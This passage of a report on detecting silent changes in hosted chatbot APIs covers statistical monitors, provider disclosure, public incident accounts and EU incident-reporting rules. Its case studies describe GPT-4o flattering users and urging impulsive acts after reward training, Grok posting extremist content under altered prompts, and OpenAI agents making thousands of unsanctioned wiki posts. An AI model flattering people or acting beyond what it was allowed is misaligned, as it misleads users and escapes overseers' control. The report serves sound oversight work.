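The main obstacle to log-probability tracking is that most services don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues requested them from every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models, though it still accepted them through its own API.

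Most of the same team then developed a method that works from the answers alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which the model has two equally likely first tokens. They call these border inputs. If the other tokens are negligible, the probability of one of the two is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is its lead in score over the other and T is the temperature. When the two are tied, d is zero and p is 50% at any temperature. Now suppose that an update moves the scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises to 50.25%, which no affordable test would detect. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so a token that used to appear half the time practically disappears. With a prompt that has a clear favourite, a low temperature has the opposite effect, because the favourite wins both before and after the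 update. The researchers prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test grows without limit for tied prompts and vanishes for all others.

Rounding produces exact ties between scores that would otherwise almost never occur, and noise in the servers makes near-ties come out differently from one request to the next. The researchers send each of a few thousand one-token prompts three times at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then collect 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and later compare these with three new answers to each. Because an unchanged prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same one three times running a quarter of the time, the method averages over several prompts.

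On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.88 at $67 a year when the researchers ran it at temperature zero, so the settings in the earlier study probably caused much of its lower score there of 0.670.

The team also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changed because Together AI, according to its own records, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on 29 January. The eight changes correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. This doesn't show that services have become less stable, because the team had selected cheap endpoints and used a different rule for flagging changes.

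When a service hides the model's reasoning, an outsider can't see the first token the model produces, and the method failed on two such endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the text of the answers instead. It sends about 800 short requests, converts the answers into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their content) and applies a permutation test to the distances between old and new answers. In trials on a model the researchers hosted themselves, the system detected a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

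They then followed one open model, Kimi K2, on several hosts in November 2025. They found no change in the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint found one. For an organisation that uses an open model, the choice of host may therefore matter as much to consistency as the choice of model.

A test can also detect a substitution that comes and goes. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask a model to pick an item, such as a letter, number or colour, from a list. Each model consistently picks some items more often than others, so the frequencies of its answers identify it fairly well. With five questions and 50 answers to each, an audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four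 models whose costs they report.

If a relay sends a fraction π of requests to a substitute model, the expected share of each answer z is a mixture of the two models' shares:

share(z) = (1 − π) × share in advertised model + π × share in substitute

The auditor can look for the substitute and the value of π that best fit the answers. In simulations with an equal mixture, the estimate of π was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three points with 200. The calculation assumes that π is the same for every kind of request. A router that sends only sensitive conversations to another model violates that assumption, and questions about colours would not reveal the substitution.

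### False alarms from repeated testing

Any statistical test sometimes signals a change when there is none, and a monitor runs thousands of tests a year. If the agency ran one independent test an hour at the usual 5% level, it would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm on the first day and could expect about 440 in a year, so staff would soon stop reacting to alarms.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem in a common setup where an AI judge scores a product's answers and the operator watches for a change. The standard check on the judge compares its latest scores with human scores after every new result, at the 5% significance level. This check raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change happened.

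The field studies used cautious rules to reduce false alarms. The log-probability study set a threshold of 12 standard deviations, and the border-input study required a difference to last at least four days. Nobody can say exactly how many false alarms remain.

Leshin and colleagues and Li use tests whose error rate stays under control however often someone looks. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new result multiplies it by a factor:

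W = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ, with eᵢ = 1 + λᵢ(q − gᵢ)

In Li's version, gᵢ is the latest measurement, q is the average measurement before monitoring began, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before seeing the result. If nothing has changed, gᵢ equals q on average, so each factor averages 1 and the wealth does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An agency that raises the alarm only at a wealth of 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, even if it checks every hour for years. If measurements have fallen, the bets tend to win and the wealth grows.

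Tuning a detector to avoid false alarms usually makes it detect real changes later or miss more of them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of method as a balance between false alarms and delay. In Li's tests, a conventional detector tuned to avoid false alarms detected a real change of judge only 8% of the time. The acceptable delay depends on how much harm the chatbot could do in the meantime. At 20,000 conversations a month, a change that goes undetected for four days affects about 2,700 conversations.

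Li's main concern is that the judge may have changed rather than the product. The agency faces this too if it uses an AI judge to score its regression set, because the judge is usually another company's model behind another API. Li keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and has the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. The answers and human scores never change, so only a change in the judge can widen the gap between its scores and the human ones. When Li replaced one version of the judge with another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

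### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods reveals what the provider changed, and some of the changes they detect matter little to users. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged an endpoint run by the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study altered only how the service wrote out the tokens, not their probabilities. Miao and colleagues found that their test often rejected an endpoint after they changed the settings, even though it still served the right model. With one DeepSeek model, moderate changes such as an instruction to answer in lower case led to rejection in at least 99% of audits.

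An alarm therefore justifies running the regression set but not switching the chatbot off. If the agency restarted its record after every alarm, it might never accumulate much of one.

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a narrow but harmful change may set off no alarm. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token. They argue that such cases are rare because most realistic changes alter the model's parameters. Changes to the weights would plausibly affect the first token, and a new system prompt probably would too, since the model reads it before the letter "x". Changes to safety filters and routers are harder to detect. If a provider removed a filter that blocks advice on overdoses, or began to send questions about medicines to a cheaper model, the response to "x" could stay the same.

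A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and treat them differently. Chauvin and colleagues think this unlikely, because inconsistencies might expose the provider and cause a worse scandal than an undisclosed update would. Still, an agency has good reason to run its regression set on a regular schedule even when the alarm has not gone off, though it can do so less often than it would without an alarm.

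### What providers disclose

Outside tests can't identify the cause of a change, so the agency depends on the provider's documents to learn it. Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, examines how much those documents reveal. Its Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether a changelog mentions changes to safety filters and how much notice customers get before a model is retired. Abraham and Bucknall applied it to nine companies that offer their own models through an API. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

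The nine companies publish safety evaluations. Seven give quantitative results, and six compare successive versions. But Abraham and Bucknall could not find a way, at any of the companies, for an outsider to confirm that the model an API serves is the one the company evaluated. They call this kind of link a chain of custody, the legal term for records showing that a piece of evidence in court is the item the police collected. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers request snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not specify which snapshot produced which result.

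Anthropic came closest to linking its evaluations to the model in service. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final snapshot, although some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest figures from several internal versions. But the customer still has to take the company's word that the weights, system prompt and filters in service match those in the evaluation. The companies behind the seven consumer chatbots do not disclose their snapshots, so customers cannot tell even which snapshot they are using.

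Changelogs give only limited help. Eight of the nine companies keep one, but the entries cover new models and prices more thoroughly than changes to existing models, and only two companies flag safety-relevant changes in theirs. OpenAI disclosed more when it updated the free version of ChatGPT in October 2026, after the scorecard. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI published a comparison of the 7 and 29 October versions. The newer version's health answers were about 12% shorter, its score on a health benchmark was 48.2, down from 50.4, and it made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. With this information, an organisation whose staff used that chatbot would know when to divide its record and what to test again.

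One person did all the scoring for the scorecard. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would disagree. The one-point gap between OpenAI and Cohere, which came second, could easily be a matter of judgement. Cohere is slightly ahead in percentage terms, because two questions about consumer chatbots don't apply to it. The findings that no company meets certain criteria are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. Even so, a zero means only that they found no public evidence of a practice, and the company may still follow it internally. Meta may have scored low partly because its API was open only to a limited group for some of the study.

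*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score of major developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and companies added to the index, rather than to greater secrecy.

### Names that stay while models change

DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat, available from May 2024, through its ten releases so that existing software would keep working. In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that the alias now pointed to its V4-Flash model and would stop working on 24 July, and that customers should request deepseek-v4-flash instead. On 31 July, the company also reused this more specific-looking name for a new version, which had the same architecture and size but fresh post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. It left its own app and website on the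 old version for the time being. When the final V4-Pro came out in August, DeepSeek (2026) again told API customers that the model names remained unchanged.

The next change may have been larger. According to *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a 10 September post on the commentary blog The AI Downside, DeepSeek planned to send all V4-Pro requests to the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September. It is unclear whether this happened on time, because the price list Miao and colleagues checked on 18 September still included deepseek-v4-pro as a separate, more expensive model. By November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) was using the name deepseek-flash, without a version number.

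DeepSeek announced most of these changes in its log, so an agency that read the log could have divided its own record at the date of each announced change. But it could not have kept using the earlier version under the same name, which is the purpose of a fixed snapshot.

Stronger guarantees are technically possible. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall also examined, identifies each version of a deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files do. An evaluator who notes the hash can later request the same version and confirm that it is identical to the one evaluated. None of the other companies in the sample offers this. The hash would rule out a change of model, but it can't guarantee identical answers, since hardware and server load still affect rounding.

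Among the same seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts differ in other ways that affect users. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies its own content filter to OpenAI's models by default. A model's record on one host therefore does not automatically apply to a model of the same name on another.

### Contract terms that restrict testing

Some customers may hesitate to run the tests described above because the provider's terms of service could forbid them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Cohere explicitly bars use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to develop competing products, which a company might apply to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's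 access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports.

Counting both kinds of clause together probably overstates the obstacle for a public agency. An agency that checks whether its own chatbot still works is not building a rival model, and Anthropic's dispute was with a direct competitor. The clauses matter more to independent researchers, who test many companies' models and publish the results. Smaller organisations rely on their warnings. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking if researchers disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

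### Three triggers for disclosure

Existing rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without making clear which changes qualify. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI do give a threshold, but it is based on the amount of computing and mainly concerns further training, so it does not cover most changes to prompts, filters or routers. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty for the provider:

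| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts under an unchanged name | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, document search, routing, tools, tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or computing allowance | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

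The component trigger would fill the largest gap in outside monitoring. It would cover a removed filter or a redirected category of questions even if the answer to "x" stayed the same. It would also have applied to the changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025. But only the provider knows when it has changed a component, so outsiders would struggle to enforce the duty.

Outsiders could check the drift trigger with methods like those of Leshin and colleagues, but the threshold is hard to set. The most sensitive tests detect a single step of further training, and a duty to report every change that small would make the important ones hard to find. A loose threshold would miss changes that matter to a few users. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which kinds of behaviour should count. They also warn that providers may learn to keep their models steady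 on the reference prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere, and suggest changing the prompts from time to time or giving qualified testers a private set.

An agency with enough bargaining power could ask for something similar in its contract without waiting for legislation. Notice of component changes would be the most useful part, because the agency's own tests are least able to detect those changes.

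## Cases in which a chatbot's behaviour changed in service

Since April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published accounts of changes that made a chatbot worse while people were using it. Outside monitoring can show that a service has changed, but these accounts also give the cause, the checks that failed to stop the change, and usually the dates when the company found and fixed the problem.

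### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Infobae, one Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

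OpenAI had changed the model's weights through further training. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

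OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery, even though the company's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, discourages it. Before the launch, some of the staff who try out each model by hand said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and launched the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted the model to have.

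The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new training had also used as a reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. An agency that judged its chatbot by claimants' satisfaction ratings would have the same problem.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday, public complaints were widespread (VentureBeat, 2025) and it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days and full repair about five. OpenAI did not publish the number of affected conversations, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's user count as 500 million a week. The company had not announced the update in advance because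 it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little.

### Claude's infrastructure faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the model.

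The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

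A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user makes many requests. If 1% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 requests would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. But the errors came in clusters, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and the contradictory reports made the fault harder to diagnose. The rate also varied by cloud service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

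A second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, for example. According to a notice from Anthropic, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the resulting trouble with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 produced corrupted text until 2 September.

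The third fault was a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround had been hiding it. Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug.

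Anthropic's evaluations had not detected these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company began investigating only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

The tests described earlier would also have had difficulty detecting the routing fault in its first weeks. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about 16 of the 2,000 in the agency's regression set would have gone to the wrong servers. Only some of those would have produced a bad answer, and the agency could easily have mistaken the few extra bad flips for chance. A monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

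### Grok's altered instructions in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which it ran there with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

In one of these incidents, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that whoever made the change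 had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Less than eight weeks later, altered instructions reached Grok by another route. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July unexpectedly brought back a set of discarded instructions. Grok's offensive posts that followed, in which it called itself "MechaHitler", led to a public apology. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

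xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, according to a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, so detection took no more than about 13 hours. Engineers then removed instructions one at a time to see which were responsible. One of the lines they identified told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The second might look harmless to a reviewer, but it would lead a chatbot to answer an extremist post in kind.

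### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is the most detailed comparable account from 2026. It covers three changes, none of which affected customers who called the models directly through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company tried to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision.

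The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model continued to edit files without a record of why it had chosen those edits. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff had not caught the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

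Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of the model's text. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During its later investigation, the company ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A small test can easily miss a drop of that size. If that means three percentage points, and a tenth of the tasks change result between the two versions, the drop would be only about 1.3 standard errors with 200 tasks but more than four with 2,000.

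One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026), which is much stronger evidence than an ordinary complaint. The records showed that the agent had shifted from researching problems first to editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's conclusions, but the symptoms match closely. An organisation that keeps its conversation logs can compare earlier and later behaviour in the same way when staff suspect a decline.

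### The cases side by side

The times in this table run from the start of each change. "Repair" means the fix, the withdrawal of the change or, for Grok in July, the shutdown.

| Case | Layer changed | Time to detection | Time to repair | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Model weights | 3 days | 5 days | User feedback and internal signals |
| Claude routing, 2025 | Router | About 3 weeks or more | 30 days | User reports |
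| Claude text generation (two faults), 2025 | Serving software | 10 days or less at first | 2 to 18 days, depending on the model | Investigation and user reports |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Hours | Hours | Not stated, but the replies were public |
| Grok, July 2025 | System prompt | 13 hours or less | 16 hours | xAI's observation of public replies |
| Claude Code effort setting, 2026 | Reasoning setting | Soon after launch | 34 days | User complaints |
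| Claude Code lost reasoning, 2026 | Product software | More than a week to find the cause | 15 days | User reports |
| Claude Code length limit, 2026 | System prompt | 4 days | 4 days | Broader tests after user reports |

Only the first of these changes altered a model's weights. Using a fixed snapshot would have protected an operator from that change, but not from the faults in Claude's routing and serving software, which occurred without changing the model identifier.

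Failures were detected fastest when they were extreme and publicly visible, as with Grok's posts on X, where xAI found the fault within hours. A benefits chatbot answers each claimant privately, so the agency running it should not expect to find a fault that quickly.

### Whether failures cluster around changes

An operator should be most watchful in the days after an update if failures mostly follow changes, but equally watchful every week if they arrive at a steady rate. In all the cases above, the trouble began with a change, and it usually ended when the company undid the change or fixed the mistake in it. Trouble that ends this way is better evidence that the change was the cause than the timing alone, but a reversal doesn't always provide that evidence. Anthropic also reversed the token-selection change on Sonnet 4, but only as a precaution, because it could not reproduce the bug there.

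These cases can't establish that most failures follow changes, because companies write such accounts when they have found a change to blame. If an unchanged chatbot gives one dangerous answer to an unusual question, the company has no update to withdraw and probably won't publish a technical report. Changes are also so frequent that some failures will closely follow one by coincidence. If a provider changed something every two weeks, half of all failures would occur within a week of the latest change even if the changes had no effect. A fair test would compare the rate of failures per conversation soon after a change with the rate later on, but none of the accounts provides those figures.

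These cases are good evidence that faults don't occur at a steady rate. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests rose twentyfold in less than four weeks. An average over six months would hide such a peak, and a single check on 6 August would have missed it.

A later change may also expose a fault that has existed for a long time. The August traffic change made an existing routing error much worse, and the removal of Anthropic's workaround exposed another bug that the workaround had hidden for eight months. Neither change was a model update, so an operator who tests only after announced model updates would miss both.

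Behaviour can also drift gradually over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and investigators then found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

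OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for creature metaphors when it trained that personality, and the habit had spread to answers that didn't use the personality. The company retired the personality in March 2026, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit. The goblin metaphors were mostly harmless, but overconfident medical advice could gradually increase in the same way, and each release might pass a comparison with the one before it. Also comparing every new version with the original would make gradual changes easier to see.

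### Whether users notice before monitoring does

Users noticed both sets of Claude faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. The GPT-4o case is less clear, because OpenAI was watching internal signals as well as user feedback. The earliest warning came before the launch, from expert testers who read the model's answers and felt that something was off. User complaints also led OpenAI to look at its models' verbal habits for the first time, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included.

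*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers a wider range of AI failures and classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that no automatic alert revealed them and they came to light weeks or months later through an audit, a user complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, and the taxonomy counts one whole class of failure as silent by definition, which raises the figure. The result is still reasonable evidence that automatic monitoring often misses failures, but it does not show how often users were the first to notice them.

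By contrast, OpenAI's own tests found the regression in its October 2026 update to the free version of ChatGPT before release. Besides the declines already described, the score on a harder set of health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8, and the score on a mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7, according to Infobae. OpenAI released the version anyway, so users still experienced the decline. The update did make fewer factual errors than the August model, and OpenAI had intended it to be briefer and less flattering.

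After the flattery update, OpenAI made two promises that apply to that release. It said it would explain known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones, and in this case it did. It also said it would treat problems such as hallucination as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It is harder to tell from outside whether it kept the second promise, because the company could have considered the extra errors and decided they were acceptable.

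Complaints can also mislead. In autumn 2025, OpenAI investigated growing reports that its coding agent Codex had got worse. Its *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and smaller problems, but no single large fault that would explain a consistent decline. Willison remarks that complaints about degraded models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic received accurate reports in early August 2025 but at first could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback.

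The published cases also overstate, perhaps by a lot, how often users find a problem before the company does. When a company catches a bad version before release, there is usually no incident to write about.

A small organisation should rely on complaints even less than these companies do. OpenAI took three days to recognise the flattery problem, with hundreds of millions of users. The agency has about 2,000 conversations in three days. A fault affecting 0.8% of its conversations would affect 160 a month, and if one affected user in 200 complained, the agency would receive less than one complaint a month.

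Its users may also not recognise the fault. Programmers notice when an agent repeats itself or breaks their code, but a claimant who asks whether they qualify for a benefit usually can't tell that the answer is wrong, and a user who is flattered may enjoy it. The agency therefore needs people who know the rules to read a sample of ordinary conversations, including ones nobody has complained about.

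### What case reports leave out

Case reports cannot give a failure probability, because they rarely give both the number of failures and the amount of use. Anthropic's 2025 account gives the share of requests that went to the wrong servers but not the share that produced a bad answer. For GPT-4o, we know the number of weekly users but not how many conversations were harmful. The reports also don't allow a fair comparison of companies. Anthropic appears in more rows of the table than OpenAI or xAI, but it has also published unusually detailed accounts, so the higher count is no reason to think its service is less reliable.

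The public record depends on what companies choose to disclose. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that the company introduced a framework for disclosing such events later that month and revealed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. The number of public incidents therefore rose suddenly in September because OpenAI's reporting had changed.

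No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode, according to Fortune (2026), though the EU's AI Act may have required a report to regulators. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. Even a mandatory report to a regulator may therefore be of little use to a customer checking whether a service has had problems.

The table omits failures that nobody noticed, because every fault in it eventually produced something that a user or a member of staff could recognise as odd. If an update made a benefits chatbot slightly too strict about who qualifies, some people would not apply. They would have no reason to complain, and the provider would have nothing to investigate.

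## What should count as a major incident

Even when staff notice a failure, they still have to decide whether it ends the clean record. Suppose the agency's log for its six months, about 120,000 conversations, contains these events:

- The chatbot gave a claimant the wrong deadline, and a payment arrived nine days late.
- Three times, it drafted a letter that promised too much money, and a member of staff corrected the letter before it went out.
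- It was unavailable for four hours one afternoon.
- A user tricked it into writing insults and posted them online.

Over the same six months, a manager could truthfully report no incidents by counting only deaths and injuries, one by counting any loss to a claimant, or six by counting everything that went wrong. Governments face the same choice when they decide which failures AI companies must report, and their definitions vary about as much as these three.

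### From hazard to disaster

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published working definitions in 2024 that separate events by whether harm has happened and how severe the harm is. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. An AI incident is one that does lead to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure such as the power supply, to human rights and related legal protections, or to property, communities or the environment.

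A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm of one of these kinds. Disruption to infrastructure must also be irreversible to qualify. The most severe category is an AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

If a chatbot has a fault that makes it tell callers to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, the fault is a hazard as soon as it exists. It leads to an incident when a caller falls ill and to a serious incident when one dies. These terms let an operator record a dangerous fault before it harms anyone. They don't settle which of the three should end a clean record, and what counts as "serious" remains a matter of judgement.

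### The EU's serious incident

The EU's AI Act attaches a legal duty to a similar list. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
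- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that any one of these is enough. The word "serious" qualifies every item except the one on rights, which matters to a benefits agency. Read literally, the definition could cover a single refusal of benefits that unlawfully discriminated against a claimant, even if the agency paid the money a week later.

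DLA Piper reports that industry has widely criticized many of the terms as vague or undefined. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline and opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The draft lists the purposes of reporting, including early warning for authorities and quick correction of faults.

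Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets out who must report incidents and when. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop such a system, or have one developed, and offer it or put it into service under their own name. High-risk uses include assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, so the agency's chatbot could come under the duty when it moves from routine questions to sensitive work.

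A provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days after the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. It is two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

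Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An agency that uses an alias can't guarantee this alone, because the model's developer might replace the snapshot behind it during the investigation.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefit decisions. Providers need to check which date applies to their system.

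Companies that develop general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, have a separate duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires these companies to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code sets deadlines similar to those in Article 73 and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model's weights leave the company's control.

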